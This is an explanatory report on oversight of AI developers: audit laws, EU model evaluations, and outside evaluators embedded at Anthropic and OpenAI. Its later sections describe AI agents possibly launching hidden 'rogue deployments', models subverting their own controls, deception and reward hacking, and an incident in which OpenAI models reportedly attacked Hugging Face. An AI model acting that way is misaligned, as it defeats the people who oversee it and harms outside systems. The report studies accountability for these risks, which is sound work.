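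With limited staff, the Office can send many requests for information but can probably carry out only a few full evaluations. That may be enough to deter false claims if companies cannot predict which models it will evaluate. The Office will also have to set common standards for evaluators because their methods, according to the guidelines, may at first be inconsistent.

The AI Office is independent of the developers but not of trade relations with the United States, because it is part of the Commission, which also negotiates trade. In 2025 the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025). Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) warned that the new powers could worsen relations with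 US companies. Bloomberg notes that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target those companies. No public evidence shows that this pressure has changed the inquiry, and Bloomberg's sources gave no reason why the decision might slip to January.

### Models kept outside the EU

Foreign companies that place a model on the EU market must appoint a representative in the EU. The rules apply wherever the laboratory is located, so a company in California that sells access to customers in France must let the Commission evaluate the model, even if the weights never leave the United States.

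A company's internal use of a model can also bring the model under the AI Act. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a company may be treated as placing a model on the market when it builds the model into its own system and puts that system into service. An exception for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so a frontier model that staff used in a company's Dublin office might fall under the Act. If only its California staff used the model, and it supported no product or service in the EU, the Commission would have little basis for demanding access.

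This gap could matter even for models that Europeans do use. A company might keep its most capable model unreleased in the United States and use it to train a smaller one for sale in the EU, a technique known as distillation. The company would have to document the smaller model, but under the guidelines it would not have to count the computation used to train the larger one. The smaller model could therefore fall below the 10²⁵ threshold even if the larger one was far above it.

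The Act may still influence what companies do outside the EU. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the Code's safety chapter could shape global expectations. A company that has built a testing programme for Europe may also find it simpler to use the same one everywhere. But the company could drop those tests for a model it kept out of the EU, and the Commission would have no power under the Act to object.

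## Audit laws in New York City, the EU, Illinois and California

EU law allows the European Commission to examine AI models itself. Some other laws require companies to hire an independent auditor, and others regulate the people who sell audits. In July 2023, New York City became the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

### Hiring algorithms in New York City

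The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, ranks or sorts job applicants and strongly influences hiring or promotion decisions. Each year, an employer that uses such a tool must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results for people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, and combinations of these. The employer must post the audit results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool.

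The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. If the tool selects applicants, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. If it gives scores, the auditor does the same with the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose a tool screens 400 people, 100 from each of four groups:

| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
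|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 45 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black women | 35 | 35% | 0.70 |

Women as a whole have a selection rate of 40%, compared with 47.5% for men, so their impact ratio is 0.84. Black applicants also have an impact ratio of 0.84 compared with white applicants. The much lower ratio for Black women appears only when the auditor combines sex and race.

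Under the four-fifths rule, a common test in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.70, keep using the tool and still comply with the city's law, although it might face a claim under federal discrimination law.

The city's rules give the formula, but according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), auditors have to work out how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An audit may leave out some historical data, such as a particular period, if it discloses the choice. It may also omit groups that make up less than 2% of the data. Most employers lease their tools from software vendors, so neither they nor their auditors usually have access to the model's internal workings or training data. An auditor can calculate the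 ratios from hiring records alone, but will struggle to explain a low one.

### Why missing audits did not prove a breach

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit. The sample was largely companies that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for other kinds of work.

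These figures don't establish widespread lawbreaking, because an employer without an audit might not use a hiring algorithm at all, or might use one that the law doesn't cover. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of human recruiters. Two employers could therefore lease the same software and only one would need an audit, depending on how much weight each gave to the score.

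Outsiders cannot tell how many of the 391 employers needed an audit. Assuming that all 18 employers that posted an audit needed one, the compliance rate would be 90% if the law covered 20 employers and 6% if it covered 300. The study calls this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law. When the researchers wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

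The published results also looked unusually good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that threshold. Several said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer had removed a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began their search, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

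Employers had a reason to hide bad results, though none of this proves that they did. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year. A discrimination case can cost far more, and a posted audit gives the plaintiff evidence. *Null Compliance* suggests that some lawyers may have advised clients that withholding an audit was less risky than posting it.

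The law did change some conduct. One company told the researchers that it had stopped using hiring algorithms for jobs in New York City to comply, but still used them elsewhere. The change protected only applicants in the city from any bias in the algorithms.

### The Comptroller's review

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and at first relied on complaints. Few applicants know that an algorithm has scored them, let alone that an audit is missing, and the researchers knew of no complaints when they published.

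In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the department's work, calling enforcement "ineffective" and criticising the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance checks (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations at 32 companies, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The staff presumably called the violations "possible" because they also had trouble establishing which tools the law covered. Even so, the gap suggests that the department was missing problems visible in the evidence it already had.

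Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department kept incomplete records, did little proactive enforcement and did not adequately review the bias audits. The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

### Platform audits under the EU's Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the Act, which include assessing the risks created by its recommendation algorithms. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is negative or positive with comments, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or explain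 why it will not.

The company must publish the audit and its response within three months of receiving the audit. It may remove confidential passages from the public version, but the Commission receives the full text. An employer in New York can quietly shelve a bad audit, but a platform that did so would be withholding it from a regulator that knows it is due.

The company chooses its own auditor, but Article 37 of the Act restricts the choice. The auditor must not sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. It cannot audit the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee cannot depend on the result.

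Some duties are easy to audit. A platform must keep a public archive of its advertisements, and anyone can open an entry to see whether it names who paid. Other duties require judgement, such as the duty to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to the public. Two competent auditors could examine the same recommendation algorithm and disagree about whether the company had done enough.

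On 5 December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million in its first decision that a company had broken the Digital Services Act. It found that X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about which accounts had been verified, that its advertising archive lacked information such as who had paid for an ad, and that X obstructed researchers' access to public data. The Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, before the first audits were due, so it did not need an audit to start the case. X challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in February 2026.

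### Illinois requires yearly audits

Illinois enacted the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) in July 2026. It applies to the same companies as California's SB 53 and, like that law, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. Unlike the frontier AI laws of California and New York State, it also requires an independent audit every year from January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

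The auditor's main task is to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the law's requirements, including the developer's own framework. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as passed by the state Senate, requires the developer to give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted copies of its published documents. If a developer's framework promises a hacking test before every release, the auditor can ask for the records of each test and compare their dates with the release dates. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls and explain any material deviation from the requirements.

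The developer may impose security rules on the auditor, such as requiring on-site review and restricting note-taking or copying. These rules protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot keep copies of the evidence may find it harder to defend an unwelcome conclusion later.

Developers choose and pay their auditors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's outcome. The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. The text has no equivalent of the EU's ten-year limit or its 12-month ban on selling related services.

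Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Accounts differ on whether officials can see the unredacted report. National Law Review reports that they receive it, but the Senate's text allows redactions even when officials ask for access. The same text exempts unredacted reports the state holds from public records requests, so legislators evidently expected officials to obtain some. If officials cannot see the full report, the state will have to trust the developer's explanation of what it removed.

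A developer that fails to commission an audit, or breaks its own framework, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, $3 million is 0.03% of revenue. The Digital Services Act allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, which would be $600 million for the same company.

### California regulates auditors but does not require audits

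In September 2026 California passed two laws on AI auditors. From January 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. A covered audit examines the controls or systems a company needs to comply with state law. SB 813 creates a voluntary credential for auditors that demonstrate expertise in assessing AI risks. The law calls these auditors independent verification organizations.

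Neither law requires a company to hire an auditor, but SB 813 offers an incentive. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). A developer could present its audit as evidence that it took care. According to Mondaq, courts may accept an audit as a mitigating factor, but the exact meaning of the quoted phrase is unclear.

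The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) sets rules on auditors' independence. Auditors cannot examine their own earlier work or take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They cannot assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the company in the previous 12 months. People working on the audit cannot negotiate for a job with the company during the audit.

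An earlier version would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after finishing the audit. The legislature removed that rule, so an auditor could apply for a job there immediately after signing a favourable report. Licensed accountants can follow the rules of their own profession instead. SB 813 lets credentialed auditors charge market rates to the companies they assess, provided the payment does not depend on the result.

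AB 1405 requires auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. Their reports must list anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, and any material gaps in their evidence or access. These disclosures would help an outsider judge how much to rely on the conclusion, but the auditor gives the report to the company, which does not have to publish it. The public registry contains information about auditors but not audit results.

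Nine days after signing the laws, Governor Newsom made several deadlines earlier. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires the agency to publish the criteria for credentialed auditors by May 2027 instead of January 2028, and to open the registry by December 2027 instead of January 2029. The order does not change the date from which auditors must be registered. In the order, Newsom also asked for advice on amending the state's safety laws, including whether auditors should verify the frameworks and risk assessments required by SB 53 and work permanently inside AI companies.

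The four systems compare as follows:

| | New York City | EU platforms | Illinois | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs an audit | Employers using covered hiring tools | Very large platforms and search engines | Large frontier developers | Nobody |
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | The employer | The platform | The developer | Any company that wants an audit |
| Standard | Impact ratios, with no pass mark | Duties in the Act | Duties in the Act and the developer's own framework | Recognised industry standards, where available |
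| What is published | Audit results | Report without confidential passages, and the company's response | Summary and redacted report | Details of the auditor only |
| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1 million, then $3 million | Auditor loses registration; possible referral to the attorney general |

### Which of New York's problems the new laws fix

Illinois largely solves the problem of null compliance. From January 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement every year, and the state will publish a list of those that have filed. Once the first audits are due, anyone can check the list against companies' websites to see whether any reports are missing. A company could still stay off the list by never filing, but few businesses with revenue above $500 million could train a frontier model without attracting attention. Similarly,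 in the EU, the Commission formally names the platforms that must be audited. California doesn't require any company to have an audit report, so a missing report there won't indicate a violation.

Illinois also places the duty on the company that built the model. A frontier developer already has its own test records and code, while a New York employer may have to persuade a vendor to hand over information about software it rents.

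In New York, an audit can reveal a very low impact ratio without establishing any breach. In Illinois, if an auditor finds that a developer broke its framework, the attorney general can sue over it. But as under SB 53, the developer writes the framework and can promise less. A Massachusetts Senate bill would address this by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026). Anthropic supports the bill, while OpenAI has backed a narrower version.

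Illinois requires developers to publish their audits whatever the result, which should reduce the selective publication suspected in New York. California's laws allow selective publication, so a company there could commission two audits, publicise the better one and leave the other unpublished. The auditor who carried out the unpublished audit would have to keep the records for ten years. An investigator could find them later, but only after learning that the audit had taken place.

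The Comptroller's review showed that a regulator also has to check the audits it receives. Illinois currently requires audits, but the Senate's text does not require any official to repeat an auditor's work and contains no penalty for a careless auditor. California does not currently require audits, but it has stronger rules for auditors. Members of the public can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove the auditor from the registry. SB 813 adds procedures for suspending a credentialed auditor who, for instance, misrepresents facts in an audit report.

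### Who should pay the auditor

All four systems let the audited company choose its auditor. A ban on fees that depend on the result stops a company from paying a bonus for a clean report, but the auditor still knows it may lose next year's contract over a harsh one. Rif Saurous of the evaluation organisation METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, quoted in CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

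*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, reports an experiment on this problem among industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire auditors to measure their emissions. Under the usual system, auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported far more truthfully, and the plants reduced their pollution.

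The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much random assignment alone would achieve. A pollution reading is also much easier to repeat than a judgement about whether a developer followed its safety framework. Even so, the experiment suggests that a ban on success fees leaves much of the problem unsolved. California's expert group has recommended that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself.

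### The case for audits and the objections

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the public cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. A yearly audit gives an outsider access to confidential records and requires that outsider to interpret the company's promises. If Illinois's law had covered OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor would have had to state in writing whether the company had complied with its framework. OpenAI could have disputed the auditor's conclusion, but the public would have had a third interpretation besides the company's and a watchdog's.

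The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group, opposed SB 813 because it considers AI auditing too immature for the state to credential auditors. It argued that audit methods vary with the system, the risk and the purpose of the audit, so a government that endorses some auditors now may entrench weak techniques. The group also objected that the bill did not require auditors to have a minimum record of completed audits or to have their methods independently validated. Its members include OpenAI, which nevertheless endorsed the bill, and EY, which sells audits.

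Illinois faces the same difficulty because its auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have developed such standards over many decades, but no comparable set exists for judging whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Delaying audits until one exists would make it harder to develop, because auditors need real audits to learn which methods work. A precise standard also does not guarantee a useful audit. New York's formula is exact, but it does not measure bias by age or disability.

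The alliance would prefer companies to carry out impact assessments and run risk management programmes. These could improve a company's decisions, but outsiders would again have to rely on the company's account of the results.

A shortage of auditors may explain some of the missing reports in New York, where a new industry had to serve many employers. Illinois needs far fewer audits because its law probably covers only a handful of developers. But each audit will be much harder, and strict independence rules would shrink the pool of qualified auditors, as they would for the EU's model evaluators.

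An auditor could also confirm that a developer held every meeting and wrote every document it promised in its framework, without learning whether the model is dangerous. The Illinois text requires a detailed assessment of internal controls but does not require the auditor to test a model. Such an audit can still reveal that a developer broke its promises, but customers or judges may take a finding of compliance to mean that the model is safe.

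To limit this false comfort, California's laws require the state to declare that it does not endorse registered auditors or the systems they examine, but that may not be enough. The Business Software Alliance warned that a state credential can itself give an auditor credibility with customers, courts and the public. It also fears that companies will feel obliged to buy voluntary audits to protect themselves in lawsuits. That would bring California closer to a general audit requirement, but companies would choose what the auditor examines and whether anyone else sees the result.

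In November, California's expert group proposed a much stronger system in *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. The state would set baseline safety standards, and licensed auditors would turn them into tests and run those tests throughout a model's development. Auditors would have sufficient access to the models and send regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials could order an immediate shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe, and the developer could then challenge the order in court.

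These proposals would set a common standard for auditors and give someone the power to act on audit findings. They need new legislation, which legislators can introduce when they return to Sacramento on 7 December. Congress may also intervene. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require independent audits under a single national standard in order to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

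## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

Illinois will not require audits of frontier developers until January 2028, but several of the largest developers have voluntarily begun to let outside evaluators examine their internal models and records, sometimes in the developer's offices. The developer and the evaluator agree on what the evaluator may see, what it may publish and what the developer may remove. Readers need to know those terms to judge the published result.

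### Levels of access and levels of assurance

The EU's Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access. This may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but the Code does not specify what access each phrase entails. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels that they believe match these phrases. The last column below applies the levels to a developer's claim that model M scored below the limit on test T.

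| Level | What the evaluator gets | When it might be suitable | What the evaluator could find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 ("best practice") | Black-box access and minimal information | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk | Whether the model supplied gets a similar score again |
| AL2 ("the state of the art") | Grey-box access and substantial information | A significant jump in capability | Whether the developer's settings and internal results support the score |
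| AL3 ("more innovative") | White-box access and comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the result | Whether M would score higher after further training or without its refusals |

Grey-box access can make a test more precise as well as deeper. Suppose a model assigns a 45% probability to the right answer but produces a wrong one. An evaluator who sees that probability learns more than one who sees only the wrong answer, and so needs fewer trials to estimate the model's ability.

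Charnock and colleagues consider the length of access separately. Evaluators may get no access before release, less than a week, or more than 20 working days. Longer access lets them design new tests and fix faulty ones, but the developer has to assign staff to supervise the evaluators and may have to delay the release.

An evaluator with deep access can still be wrong if the developer hands over a weaker model than the one it sells, or keeps a more capable one out of sight. Brundage and colleagues therefore grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

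- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about one system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information. They depend less on the company's statements and assess risks across the whole company.
- **AAL-3** removes more of the remaining assumptions, with auditors examining the full range of relevant systems and internal processes.
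- **AAL-4** lets auditors rule out any deception by the company that would materially affect their findings. A treaty between rival states would need assurance of this strength, because each would have to consider that the other might forge its records.

For the claim about model M, an auditor at AAL-1 could conclude that the model the developer supplied scored below the limit. An auditor at AAL-2 could also conclude that internal records and staff interviews match the developer's account of how it tested and released the model. Only an auditor at AAL-4 could rule out a forged log or a hidden model that would overturn the result.

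Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They say the top two levels are not yet achievable, for technical and organisational reasons, and want companies to pilot them with auditors and governments. An international agreement signed today would therefore have to accept weaker assurance than its members might want.

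### METR's assessment of four companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's pilot assessment from 16 February to 16 March 2026. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers), and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally.

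METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that could withstand serious efforts to find and stop it. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Like AAL-2, the assessment covered each company's internal use of AI and did not depend on a product launch. But METR still relied on the companies for much of its information, and it acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had joined and then left because the findings were embarrassing.

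### Two summer exercises at OpenAI

An outside review of OpenAI's internal monitoring ran from 21 July, the day the company announced that its models had attacked Hugging Face, to 11 August. The safety nonprofits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the two researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They worked on OpenAI devices that never left the premises, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site.

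The researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not verified this. OpenAI was expanding the system during the review, so the findings apply to the version that existed on 21 July.

A separate team of two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated the Hugging Face attack itself. The team began with two days on site. OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

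### METR's researchers at Anthropic

The broadest access so far is at Anthropic. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks.

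METR may examine Anthropic's models, incidents and safety practices. Examining the safety practices matters most for compliance, because it lets METR compare what Anthropic does with what it has promised.

Anthropic divides its outside evaluators into three tiers, and METR is the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can publish without the company's approval. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Two reports labelled "independent evaluation" may therefore come from evaluators with very different freedom to criticise.

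Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the evaluators' daily work better than their legal position, because a bank cannot remove its inspectors, while Anthropic invited METR and could decide not to renew the invitation.

### OpenAI's four agreements in November

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" there too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four assessors, each with a different task and different terms: Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire.

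Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the longest published engagement, in which a team of six will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will study whether training rewards such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

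For this work, Apollo can see relevant code and datasets, records of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and versions of models saved partway through training. OpenAI can withhold information when sharing it is technically infeasible, or to protect security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

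OpenAI controls conversations with staff more tightly. It chooses which employees Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest others. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. An employee could therefore hardly use this route to raise a concern without a manager finding out.

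Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from employees unless it confirms the information independently or OpenAI formally attests to it. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and publish what it found. If it couldn't access the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. OpenAI could decline, but Apollo could then say so publicly and explain how this limited the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks by staff, and an attestation would give outsiders a definite statement to hold the company to. But the rule also lets OpenAI keep some true information out of the report.

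Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a narrower task. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). They will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents. Transluce says this access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations plan a broader assessment in early 2027.

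METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and sample the model at different stages of training. METR proposed a broad survey of misalignment in October, but OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". A second METR assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two organisations agreeing on its scope.

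Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may well make OpenAI's models safer, but outsiders will learn little from it about whether OpenAI's claims are true.

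According to NPR, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. These messages could lead an evaluator to a problem nobody had thought to mention. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

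Apollo called the pilot an ambitious first step in November, but has since become more critical. By 4 December its head of research, Alex Meinke, was complaining that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If the assignment is that narrow, Apollo could work carefully for four months and still be unable to answer its third question, about models in everyday internal use.

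Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessments is designed to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. An embedded assessor could therefore spend months at the company without examining a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex.

### How to read a report with missing passages

All these evaluators see information that they cannot publish. The terms on which they can report their findings differ as follows:

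| Arrangement | What the evaluator may publish | What the company may have removed | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, four companies | A joint report, without company approval | Any non-public information about itself | Whether the missing information was important to the conclusions |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI | A broad summary | Sensitive information | Nothing about specific removals without OpenAI's agreement |
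| METR, Anthropic | Its own assessments, without company approval | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture | What kind of information is missing and whether METR thinks the removal was justified |
| Apollo, OpenAI | Two reports | Confidential information, but not merely because it is unfavourable | How the removals affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
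| Transluce, OpenAI | A report on released models only | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Whether the removals meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Differences in the third column can determine how useful a report is. The Transluce agreement allows OpenAI to request the removal of nearly any new evidence, because almost everything an evaluator learns inside a company is non-public. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete report. The agreement separately bars results about internal-only models, which outsiders cannot test. At Anthropic, METR could presumably publish a finding about a failed safety procedure if it left out customer data and the other protected details.

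A redaction statement is the evaluator's published judgement on whether the missing passages would change what a reader should conclude. The evaluator first reaches its conclusions using all the evidence. After the company removes passages, the evaluator considers whether the remaining text still fairly supports those conclusions. It publishes an unqualified statement if the text does, and otherwise warns readers which conclusions the removals affect.

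A report might conclude that a company would probably detect a rogue agent within a day. Removing the name of the company's monitoring software from the report would not require a warning, but removing a sentence explaining that the software covers only half of the company's agents would, because a reader who knew this would have much less confidence in the conclusion.

METR states at the start of its spring report that the companies removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from the cases it points out. Readers who trust METR can therefore rely on those conclusions without seeing all the evidence. However, METR admits that deciding what counted as important was subjective, and that the companies removed some interesting supporting details that the report doesn't point out.

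The statement also covers only information that the evaluator saw and the company then removed. If a company never told METR about an incident, METR's statement would not mention it. Evaluators therefore also need to report the limits on their access, as Apollo and Transluce plan to do.

The summer review at OpenAI had neither protection in full. The public received only a summary of the 61-page report given to OpenAI. METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions, so readers could not judge how much the missing material mattered. Both organisations said they expected more transparency in future.

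### The White House accord

On 29 September, after the promises of access and before the first agreements, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Anthropic says it pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators". OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

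The accord is voluntary and does not define who qualifies as an auditor. A week-long test of one model and a year-long audit of the whole company could both satisfy the pledge, even though they would support very different conclusions. It would therefore be hard to show that a signatory with any outside evaluator had broken the pledge.

OpenAI says its November assessments support its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but thinks the assessments fall well short of the employee-like access Altman had promised earlier. Unlike the accord, Altman's promise was specific enough for critics to compare with the contracts.

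A more useful pledge might commit each signatory to a yearly assessment at AAL-2 by an organisation with no financial stake in the company, and to a published redaction statement. Outsiders could then check whether a report had appeared and met those terms.

### Secrets and leaks

Anthropic says it keeps some safety information private because it could help malicious actors or because it includes commercially sensitive details, such as those about computing and training. These reasons overlap because an attacker who steals a company's training methods could sell them to a rival.

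Outside evaluators increase the number of people who know these secrets. Charnock and colleagues describe several ways this could cause harm. A dishonest evaluator might plan a cyberattack with a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, or reveal the weak points of a safety filter. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally carry useful know-how from one to another. AI companies particularly worry about these unintentional leaks, according to Reuters reporting that CNA cites.

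Companies can limit the damage by giving evaluators temporary accounts, restricting each person to the information needed for the task, splitting sensitive duties between people, and logging which files each evaluator opens. OpenAI's rule that devices stay on the premises serves the same purpose. All of these measures take staff time.

Some of these safeguards weaken the evaluation. A company that logs which files an evaluator opens can learn what the evaluator suspects, and could then prepare its explanations or tidy up related records. The European Commission can order a provider to switch off such logging during the Commission's evaluations, but an evaluator the company admits voluntarily has to negotiate for this.

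Vetting creates a similar problem. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are reasonable grounds, but OpenAI could use the same power to exclude a researcher who had criticised it. If an evaluator published how many people a company had rejected and the general reasons, readers could at least notice a suspicious pattern.

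### Consent and dependence

A company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can narrow their access or end it. Legal powers such as the Commission's are the most complete safeguard against this, and Illinois's audits will be another. Publicity is a weaker safeguard. Altman had made his promise in public, so journalists and researchers could point out that the November terms fell short of it. Apollo's right to describe its working conditions creates similar pressure. That pressure disappears if participants can leave silently, but evaluators could restore it by naming all participants at the start and reporting any that leave.

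Evaluators also need the companies' goodwill for future work. METR says that its need for strong working relationships influenced how it designed the spring pilot and which redactions it contested. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies, so a reader of the report may learn that a risk exists without learning which company handles it worst.

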